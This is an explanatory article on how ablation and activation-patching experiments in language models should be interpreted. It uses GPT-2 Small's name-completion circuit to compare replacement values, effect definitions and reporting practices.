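# What an intervention on a model component shows, and how to state it as a size or a probability

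## How components are tested by intervention

An intervention experiment changes the output of one internal part of a neural network while the network runs, and measures how the network's answer changes. Such experiments are a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A component is any internal part that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (activations are the numbers a network computes on its way to an answer). A behaviour is what the model does on a stated set of inputs, measured by a stated score.

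Before interventions became common, researchers mostly looked inside language models with probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave this limitation as a reason to intervene on heads and neurons directly.

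### A network as a causal model

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of an embedding of the token and an embedding of its position. Each layer adds to this vector twice. First, attention heads add information from earlier positions. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds an output computed from what the position already holds. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads each (144 heads in total), a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position, and 124 million parameters.

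A neural network does arithmetic on values that a researcher can read and overwrite, so the language of causal models fits it well. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the network's computation graph as a complete causal graph, in which every component is a mediator, meaning that it passes influence from the input to the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) writes a small network as a chain of three equations, which compute the first layer of hidden activations from the input, the second layer from the first, and the output from the second layer. A researcher intervenes on a value by replacing the equation that produces it with a chosen value and then running the remaining equations, so only values downstream of the change can differ.

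A researcher can run the same sentence through the same network twice, once with the intervention and once without, and compare the outputs. A medical researcher can't make this comparison for a single patient, because a patient who took drug B cannot also have taken drug A on the same occasion. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Vig and colleagues point out that it doesn't arise for networks. The output is also fixed for a given input and intervention, so a causal claim about one sentence needs no statistics.

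Heads and neurons can be read directly from the model's computational graph, but the graph doesn't determine which units are worth intervening on. A meaningful direction in activation space may combine many neurons, and finding it requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder, whose errors carry over into the experiment.

### The name-completion task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example. GPT-2 Small receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

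The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive score means the right name is more probable than the wrong one, and the exponential of the score gives the odds. Wang and colleagues measured an average score of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. The right name was more probable in 99.3% of the sentences.

The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only two names. The share of correct completions is lower. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report 92% in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%, each on its own set of sentences. So the claim that GPT-2 Small can do the task depends on the score and the sentences, even before any intervention on a component.

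The logit difference is preferable for this kind of work because the residual stream is a sum, so whatever a component adds to the stream also adds some amount to the logit difference (apart from a rescaling step just before the output). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make this argument in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They also note that a component that raises the logit of every name equally has no effect on the difference, so the score measures the choice between Mary and John, not whether a name should come next.

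This 2022 test on a 2019 model is still in use because people already know so much about the task. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and it scores between 0 and 10% on the other tasks in *MIB*. A circuit is a subset of components proposed as the part of the network that produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for this task, with a role for each head. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls it the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature and uses it to check that its methods find the right heads as well as achieve a high score. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used it because other people had fixed the heads' roles before the new experiments began, so the experimenters could not choose components to suit their theory. The task is also convenient because the answer is one token, and the names, places and sentence patterns vary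 in controlled ways. It can be used on newer models too, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) ran it on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to 4 billion parameters.

This circuit is so well known that using it can cause problems. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers who keep studying the same tasks can end up tuning their methods to them. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may also be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 recites the published circuit, including the head numbers, but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. These problems do little harm when the circuit is used to show how an intervention works.

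### One ablation and one patching run

The numbers from here on are invented but realistic. Suppose that in the clean run, which is the model's run on the sentence above, the logit difference is 3, so "Mary" is about 20 times as probable as "John".

The corrupted run uses the same prompt with one word changed, so that the second clause begins with Mary: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The score is still the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it turns negative, say −3. The corrupted prompt is also an ordinary example of the task, with the names' roles swapped, so we would expect its score to be close to the negative of the clean score. Zhang and Nanda (2023) build their corrupted prompts for this task this way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

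Now pick one attention head.

An *ablation* runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces the head's output with a value meant to remove its information, such as the head's average output. The choice of value matters a good deal. For example, the score might fall from 3 to 2.4, a drop of 0.6.

*Activation patching* replaces the head's output on one input with its output on another. Here the researcher runs the clean sentence and saves the head's output, then runs the corrupted sentence with the saved output substituted. All later layers compute with the restored value. Suppose this raises the score from −3 to 0.

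| Run | Second clause | Head's output | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | John gave a drink to | its own | 3 |
| Clean, head ablated | John gave a drink to | replacement value | 2.4 |
| Corrupted | Mary gave a drink to | its own | −3 |
| Corrupted, head restored | Mary gave a drink to | copied from the clean run | 0 |

To compare heads and sentences, researchers usually express the rise as a share of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. This is the recovery score:

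$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.5$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the full clean score. Values outside that range are possible. For example, a head that pushes the model away from the right answer can give a negative recovery. Asiaee clips negative values to 0 because the statistical method needs a bounded score, so the clipped score can't distinguish a harmful head from one that has no effect.

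A score of 0 means that the two names are equally probable, and 0.5 doesn't mean that the model is right half the time or has become half as good. A score of 0 should make a reader slightly suspicious, because a patch that merely broke the model might also produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this false positive. The corrupted run puts a high probability on the wrong name, so damage that pushes the output towards uniform guessing raises the logit difference. Their simple remedy is to look at the two logits separately and see whether "Mary" went up or "John" merely came down. A fall in "John" still isn't proof of damage, since lowering the wrong name may be part of what the head normally does.

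The second puzzle in the table is that ablating and restoring the same head, on the same pair of sentences, gave effects that differ by a factor of five. On the scale of the 6-point gap, the ablation caused a loss of 0.1 and the restoration recovered 0.5.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The vocabulary for this comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients who get them take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

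In a network, the change of sentence plays the part of the drug, the head plays the part of the aspirin, and the logit difference is the patient's health. Starting from the corrupted sentence, there are three effects to measure:

- The **total effect** is the change in score when the corrupted sentence becomes the clean one and everything in the network responds: 3 − (−3) = 6.
- The **indirect effect** through the head is the change when the sentence stays corrupted and only the head takes its clean value: 0 − (−3) = 3.
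- The **direct effect** is the change when the sentence becomes clean but the head stays at its corrupted value.

The recovery score is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Calculating the direct effect requires one more run. If the ablation in the table replaced the head's output with its output from the corrupted run, then the run that scored 2.4 is the one required, and the direct effect is 2.4 − (−3) = 5.4.

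The direct and indirect effects now sum to 8.4, although the total effect is only 6. Pearl shows that the two sum to the total in linear models. In general, the total effect equals the direct effect *minus* the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change goes from clean to corrupted, and its indirect effect through the head is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6, so the total effect is 5.4 − (−0.6) = 6.

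The drop of 0.6 and the gain of 3 differ by a factor of five because they measure indirect effects through the same head against opposite backgrounds. In the ablation, the rest of the network is processing the clean sentence and may supply much of what the head supplied. In the restoration, only the head has clean information, so the gain shows the full effect it can have alone. The two effects would be the same size in a linear network, but they aren't in this one, so a report of "the effect of the head" has to specify the direction of the experiment. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define a component's importance by writing the corrupted value into the clean run, and note that several widely used methods do the reverse.

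Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models early on, in a study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They measured the total effect as a proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Measured as a change in logit difference, the same effect is about 4.5, so its reported size depends on the choice of score. For the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and set one neuron, or a group of neurons, to the value it takes with "man". In their data, the direct and indirect effects came close to summing to the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. Additivity is therefore something to check for each behaviour.

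Papers on circuits also use "direct effect" in a different sense, to mean the part of a head's own influence on the logits that doesn't pass through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to isolate it. They replace the head's output only along the routes that lead straight to the logits, so later heads still receive the original value. An ordinary ablation changes the output along all routes at once. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out because path patching them sharply lowered the score, and two others because it raised the score.

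### What the experiment is an estimate of

So far we have measured the effect on a single pair of sentences, where it is exact. Claims about components are nearly always more general, and the effect varies from sentence to sentence. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 Small for every connection and every sentence in a set of name-completion prompts. The effects varied so much that the researchers call importance a random variable rather than a fixed property of the component.

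The general claim is therefore about an average, and someone has to say what the average is over. The exact quantity that an experiment is meant to estimate is its estimand. Asiaee writes it as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

where $X$ is an input from a declared distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a declared distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the score of one run. For the example, $\mathcal{D}$ could be all the sentence pairs that the 15 templates can produce, with the second clause's name changed in each corrupted version. $\Pi$ could be "always restore this head from the clean run", and $Y$ the recovery. An average over 500 pairs is then an estimate of $\theta$, and a confidence interval says how far off it may be.

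This can look like bookkeeping. It isn't, because without it the sentence "this head matters" is neither true nor false. Take a head that carries just one piece of information, namely whether the repeated name was the first or the second name in the opening clause. In the clean sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it was the second. Now compare two ways of corrupting that sentence:

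- "When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to". The repeated name is now the first one. The head's output differs from the clean run, so restoring it can raise the score.
- "When **John and Mary** went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to". The right answer is again "John", and the score again falls to about −3. But the repeated name is still the second one. The head's output is the same as in the clean run, and copying it across changes nothing. Recovery is exactly 0.

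The head matters under the first corruption but not the second, and both results are correct. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Small that behave almost this way. They replaced the outputs of two groups of heads, which detect the repeated name, with outputs from other sentences. When the position of the repeated name differed in those sentences, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the next heads in the circuit. When the names differed but the position was the same, it fell by under 8% of that drop. An experimenter who had tried only the second kind of replacement would probably have concluded that these heads don't matter.

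Mueller and colleagues say that the altered input largely defines the task. If researchers replace a name with one drawn at random, the experiment measures how the model picks the right name over a random one, which is a different task from picking Mary over John.

The choice of inputs also affects the result. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name got the higher logit in 23% of cases instead of 0.7%. Some of the circuit's heads also attended to different words. An average over the original templates doesn't show what a head contributes on these sentences, even though the task is the same to a human reader.

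Once the inputs, the interventions and the score are all named, "restoring this head recovers 0.5" is a definite claim that someone else can check. Readers will want to know whether the component matters, how much, and what it does. The first two questions are about the estimand, and better experiments and statistics can sharpen the answers. The third is a different kind of question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role, because the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. Restoring a head could bring the score from −3 to 0 because the head copies "Mary" to the output, because it suppresses "John", or because it only passes the position of the repeated name to later heads.

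## Choosing what replaces the component's output

To ablate a head, a researcher has to replace its output with something else. The worked example didn't specify the "replacement value", and a different one would probably have changed the size of the drop from 3 to 2.4. Some of that variation is damage from unnatural values. The rest arises because each value removes something different from the head's output and therefore tests something different.

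It helps to split a head's output in two, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, does:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over some reference set of inputs, and $\delta(x)$ is the part that changes from one input to the next. Every prompt in the name-completion task calls for a name. So $\mu$ might push the model towards names in general, and $\delta(x)$ might carry the information about which name to give.

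### Zero and mean ablation

Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros, which removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation writes $\mu$, which removes only $\delta(x)$. If the score is the probability of "Mary", zero ablation counts the general push towards names as part of the head's effect, and mean ablation doesn't, provided $\mu$ is averaged over name-completion prompts. An average over ordinary web text mostly loses that push, so mean ablation becomes closer to zero ablation.

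Zero ablation and mean ablation can disagree badly. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post from May 2026, describes a search for the head that drives one feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate features, and it was active on the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zero-ablating one head in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, but mean-ablating that head raised it by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%.

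According to the post, the network reacted unpredictably because the head's output was never exactly zero in training. Another possible explanation is that the head supplies a steady background level that the feature needs, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps. The two numbers fit both explanations equally well. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and the author warns against relying on the effect sizes.

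To remove a single head, the zeros also have to go before the output projection, the matrix that mixes the results of a layer's heads before they enter the residual stream. A natural way to code "zero out this head" overwrites some channels after the mixing, when they already contain contributions from every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two methods on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

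*Causal scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues against replacing a component's output with either zero or its mean. The mean of many natural values may itself be unnatural. If a component's outputs lie on a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. Such a value can raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to the component's normal work. Suppose a model that predicts a number happens to predict higher when an irrelevant module's output is set to its mean. Ablating that module will seem to hurt on inputs where the model already guesses too high and to help where it guesses too low.

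The Redwood researchers also worry that the network may treat a constant as a signal. In their toy example, a model normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but modules were randomly switched off during training, so it learned to fall back on M3 whenever M2 is off. If M2's average output is zero, both zero and mean ablation look the same to the model as switching M2 off, so M3 takes over and M2 seems not to matter. If M2's output is instead replaced with its output on another input, M3 stays inactive and performance falls. The researchers treat this as an argument against constants, though it seems to me that both results are correct, because the model uses M2 but doesn't need it.

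### Noise

Another option is to add random noise to the embeddings of some input tokens and use the resulting activations as the replacement. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 to find where GPT models store facts, and the method became known as causal tracing. It needs no second prompt. But the noisy embedding still depends on the original one, so it keeps an unknown amount of the original information, which varies with the noise level. Zhang and Nanda found that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right completion. Heimersheim and Nanda cite this finding and say that few researchers have used the method recently.

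Zhang and Nanda also looked at what noise does inside GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. Some late heads, called name movers, normally attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping in other tokens, patching brought the name movers' attention nearly back to its usual pattern. When they used noise instead, the name movers divided their attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21) even after patching. Noise also made one head in the first layer look harmful, which token swaps did not. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that noise can break the mechanism the experimenter is trying to locate.

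### Resampled and matched-prompt values

Resample ablation replaces the component's output with its output on another input, drawn at random from the reference set. This keeps the constant part $\mu$ and replaces $\delta(x)$ with the other input's $\delta(x')$, so the new output is always one that the component really produces. However, the new output also carries information from the other input. If that input is a sentence about Tom and Anna, the head may now promote "Tom", which adds to the damage from losing "Mary".

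Matched-prompt replacement, also called counterfactual ablation, is the activation patching used in the worked example. It removes only what differs between the two prompts and keeps the sentence pattern, the place and the verb. Mueller and colleagues use it for every evaluation in their benchmark and cite the argument that an intervention should only give a component values it would actually take.

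This method requires someone to design pairs of prompts that line up token by token. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that suitable pairs may be impossible to build for some behaviours. They also point out that the altered prompt depends on the original, so the replacement can contain information that helps with the task.

Giving one component a natural value doesn't guarantee a natural state for the whole network, because the rest of the network is still processing the original prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, and two of them are $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which never occurs naturally because it is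 $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, and all three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

An activation that strays from its natural values doesn't necessarily ruin an experiment. If later layers are insensitive to the direction of the deviation, the output is the same as without it, and Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a deviation "pernicious" if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave dormant. The patched model can then give the answer the experimenter predicted through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. Whether a deviation is harmful also depends on the claim, since one that doesn't change the final output can still mislead someone making a claim about an intermediate layer. The size of the change matters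 as well. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the patched activations.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson ask how well the model could perform a task, at best, without any information from this component. They describe two ways a replacement can lower performance. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers needed. *Spoofing* introduces wrong information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or leaves it with contradictory signals that it never encountered in training. Only the drop in performance from deletion shows how much the model relied on the component.

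They call an ablation *total* if the replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Noise and matched prompts are partial. Among total ablations, Li and Janson choose the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

$M(X)$ is the normal model's output on input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean value of $A$ and is improved by gradient descent.

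No total ablation can give a smaller average loss than $a^*$. A random replacement that ignores the input is a mixture of constants, and since none of them gives a smaller average loss than $a^*$, the mixture can't either. Because $a^*$ contains no information about the particular input, its advantage over zeros or means can't come from information about the right answer. Li and Janson conclude that any excess loss under the other total methods is due to spoofing. They accept that $a^*$ may also cause a little spoofing, since every possible value may convey some information to later layers.

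Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small in the name-completion task. The middle column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from matched prompts. They consider matched prompts the best of the earlier methods where such prompts are available.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched-prompt results | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median component) |
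| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched prompt | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, zero ablation produces about nine times the loss that removal strictly requires, and mean ablation about three times. By definition, the optimal constant gives less loss than zeros, means or resampled values, so that result isn't evidence for the method. The size of the gap and the rank correlation are informative because the definition doesn't determine either.

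Li and Janson find the same pattern when they ablate everything outside a circuit. For circuits of 1,000 connections, the loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with matched prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. Optimal ablation also makes the published name-completion circuit look closer to the best available. An automatic search finds smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss than the published one under the other methods, but the best circuit of the same size has only 29% less under optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had inflated the published circuit's loss, which is persuasive if one already believes that the circuit is roughly right.

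Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of noise. In prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", noise on the subject's tokens cut the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant cut it to 8.7%. Restoring a window of five attention layers late in the network (layers 30–34) then recovered 42.6%, while the best window under noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant, against 7.0% under noise. The peak is higher partly because they tuned the constant for each restored component to maximise recovery. That tuning can't explain the lower recovery in the middle layers, which is therefore better evidence that the constant locates the effect more precisely than noise does.

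An independent test by Mueller and colleagues was less favourable to optimal ablation. They used several replacement methods to find circuits and scored each circuit by its distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, circuits from one search method scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with matched prompts. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B the scores were close, at 0.16, 0.18 and 0.15. Mueller and colleagues expected matched prompts to score best, because the scoring also used matched prompts. To save computation, they also learned the constants separately from the circuit, whereas Li and Janson learn both together. The result therefore doesn't refute optimal ablation, but it shows that better constants don't always lead to better circuits.

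I have two reservations about replacing a component's output with an optimal constant. The constant preserves any contribution that the component makes equally on every input, so a head that always raises the probability of a name coming next can look unimportant. The constant can also be a value that the component never produces, chosen because later layers happen to work well with it.

### Six choices behind a circuit's score

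The replacement value is one of several settings in an ablation experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six that define an ablation of a circuit:

- **Granularity:** whether the parts are heads, MLPs, single neurons or learned features.
- **Component type:** whether the experimenter changes a whole part (a node), one connection between two parts (an edge), or one complete path from input to output (a branch).
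- **Value:** zeros, a mean, noise, or activations from another input.
- **Token positions:** all of them, or only specific ones.
- **Direction:** destroying the signal in a clean run, or restoring it in a corrupted run.
- **Set:** the circuit itself, or everything outside it.

They looked at seven well-known studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues tested how much this matters on the name-completion circuit. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated every head outside the circuit and found that 87% of the full model's logit difference remained. But ablating heads leaves all the connections between the circuit's own heads intact, even those that aren't part of the proposed circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the score rose to nearly 150% (*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum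 post on the same work). The isolated circuit then favours the right name by much more than the full model does, so it reproduces the model's behaviour poorly. Scores were lower when they used resampled values instead of means, and also when they ablated at every token position.

The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%. The researchers suspect that a mean over so few prompts still contains information about particular names, which pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. Dividing the average logit differences gives a different score from averaging the ratio for each prompt. Some prompts scored over 10,000%, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

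Another of their cases shows how resampling differs from mean ablation. Nanda and colleagues had proposed a circuit in the model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, and had tested it with mean ablation. With resampled values outside the circuit, accuracy fell to zero. A mean that removes the information about the sport reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. A value from an athlete in another sport pushes the model towards that sport, so its answer is always wrong. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original claim, because Nanda and colleagues wanted to find where the recall happens and weren't proposing a full circuit.

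Which circuit counts as correct can depend on what replaces a component's output, even when the model's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One program outputs, at each position, the share of earlier characters that are "x". A connection from the input to an attention head carries information about token positions, which the program needs. Token positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves this information intact and the connection appears unnecessary. Replacing it with zeros removes the information, which makes the connection essential. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but searched for it with resampling, and reported that three search algorithms did poorly. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both and made all three algorithms work on connections, all three recovered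 the circuit perfectly.

The forum post concludes that "the ablation partly determines the task". In the comments, one reader objected to the suggestion that there is often no clearly correct method. The reader argued that if a researcher states the question clearly enough, there is a correct ablation for it. On this view, zeros suit the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Resampling suits the question of what typically happens over a stated distribution, and mean ablation approximates it with less compute. The authors agreed with the main point and said they had been trying to make it.

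The authors and a reader disagreed about using the mean. If $f(x,y)$ is the output when the circuit processes $x$ and everything else takes its values $y$ from another input (the donor), the reader's ideal is $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x,y)]$, the average output over many donors. Mean ablation instead computes $f(x,\mathbb{E}[y])$, the output at the average donor. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $y$, but networks aren't linear. The authors sometimes preferred the mean because a single resampled run gives only one noisy draw from the ideal, biased towards whatever that donor contained.

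I think the reader is mostly right, but the reply doesn't fully justify zero ablation. Later layers learned to work with the component present, so replacing its output with zeros doesn't show how a network trained without the component would behave.

### Replacement values as doses

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu put all these replacement values on one scale. A neuron's activation is a single number, so any replacement for it is a point on a line. In their main experiments, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer "true" or "false" to pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons account for more than half of the total effect on the answer.

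Take a prompt and its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two, $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the prompt's own, and $v$ the replacement. The dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts. A dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt, which is matched-prompt replacement.

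Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the prompt and 2 on its partner. Then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation gives $\lambda = 2(4-0)/(-4) = -2$, well past full inversion. If the dataset mean is 5, mean ablation gives $2(4-5)/(-4) = +0.5$, which leaves half the signal in. For the partner prompt, $\Delta$ is +4 and every sign flips:

| Replacement value | Dose on the prompt (own value 6) | Dose on the partner (own value 2) |
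| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 (dataset mean) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 (midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

In the bottom row, setting the neuron to zero on the partner prompt doubles its signal instead of removing it. A researcher who tested only prompts of that type might conclude that the neuron works against the behaviour.

This is compatible with Li and Janson's view that any constant deletes all the information. After mean ablation the neuron is at 5 on both prompts, so nothing downstream can use it to tell them apart. But 5 is closer to 6 than to 2, so the model is biased towards the first prompt's answer on both. This bias is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and the dose measures it for each prompt separately.

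The dose also varies from pair to pair. If a pair's values are 5.2 and 4.8 and the dataset mean is 4, mean ablation gives the first prompt a dose of −5, because the formula divides by the pair's very small contrast. In the true/false data, doses under mean ablation reached 5.1 in size, although with balanced data they average about 0. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 (no change) or −1 (a full swap), with about equal probability. An average effect can therefore combine very different interventions. This matters because later components respond roughly in proportion to the dose between −1 and +1, but level off beyond that range.

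The formula applies only to matched pairs and a component with a single value. A head's output is a vector, and a replacement vector usually lies off the line between the two prompts' outputs, so one number can't describe it fully. The main evidence also comes from one task, measured at one token. Still, computing the doses before an experiment takes little work and shows whether a planned "removal" is closer to no change or to an inversion.

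### How to choose and what to report

A reasonable choice starts from the claim the researcher wants to make:

| Question | Replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Does the model need anything this component outputs, including its constant part? | Zeros, with a check for damage |
| Does the part that varies across the task's inputs matter? | Resampled values over many donors, or the task mean as a cheaper substitute |
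| Does one particular difference between inputs pass through the component? | The value from a matched prompt |
| How much must the model lose without information from the component? | The optimal constant |

Convenience is a weaker reason for choosing a replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between its groups of heads. But a small difference under mean ablation may be a real finding, that the varying parts of those heads' outputs matter about equally. The paper does limit its conclusion, treating a large drop only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

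*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that researchers often leave the replacement value, the score and the reference distribution implicit. A reader needs all three to interpret an effect. Researchers should also report how many inputs they averaged if they used a mean, and how they drew the donors if they resampled. They should state where in the computation and at which token positions they inserted the value. For a circuit, they should also report the rest of Miller and colleagues' six choices and the order of averaging. If they fitted an optimal constant, they should measure the effect on inputs they did not use for fitting.

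It also helps to report how unusual the altered activations are. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), records each component's mean and covariance on normal runs. It measures how far a patched value lies from that mean, relative to the normal spread, and by default flags any distance above 2. That threshold is too strict for vectors. A head's output in GPT-2 Small has 64 dimensions, and an ordinary draw from a Gaussian distribution with that many dimensions has a distance of about 8. It is safer to set the threshold using normal runs that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance. The library also labels a flagged value harmless or pernicious according to the size of its effect, but a large effect from an unusual value can still be genuine.

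The most useful addition is a second replacement value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to test circuits in five models on six tasks, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with means. When the two values give different results, as they did for the Gemma head, the report should give both numbers and list the parts of the output that each value removed.

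## What follows when performance drops or is restored

In the worked example, ablating a head lowered the logit difference from 3 to 2.4. This shows only that replacing the head's output with this particular value lowered the score by 0.6 on this sentence. An average over many sentences supports the same claim about sentences of that kind. Either result shows that the head is relevant for those inputs and that replacement value, but not that the model needs the head to pick the right name or that the head does anything specific to names.

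### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's causal ladder sorts causal questions into three levels. Questions of association ask whether two things go together. Questions of intervention ask whether changing one thing changes the other. Counterfactual questions concern a single case, and ask whether its outcome would have been different if one thing had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't settle questions on the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the ladder to refusal, where a model declines a harmful request:

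| Level | Question | A positive result supports | It doesn't support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do some activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) |
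| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change would have made the model refuse? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

Ablation and activation patching give evidence about interventions. But when researchers ablate a circuit and see the behaviour change, they often report that the circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour, which Joshi and colleagues classify as a claim at the counterfactual level. They argue that the evidence shows only that the chosen ablation has an effect on the tested prompts, and doesn't yet single out one location.

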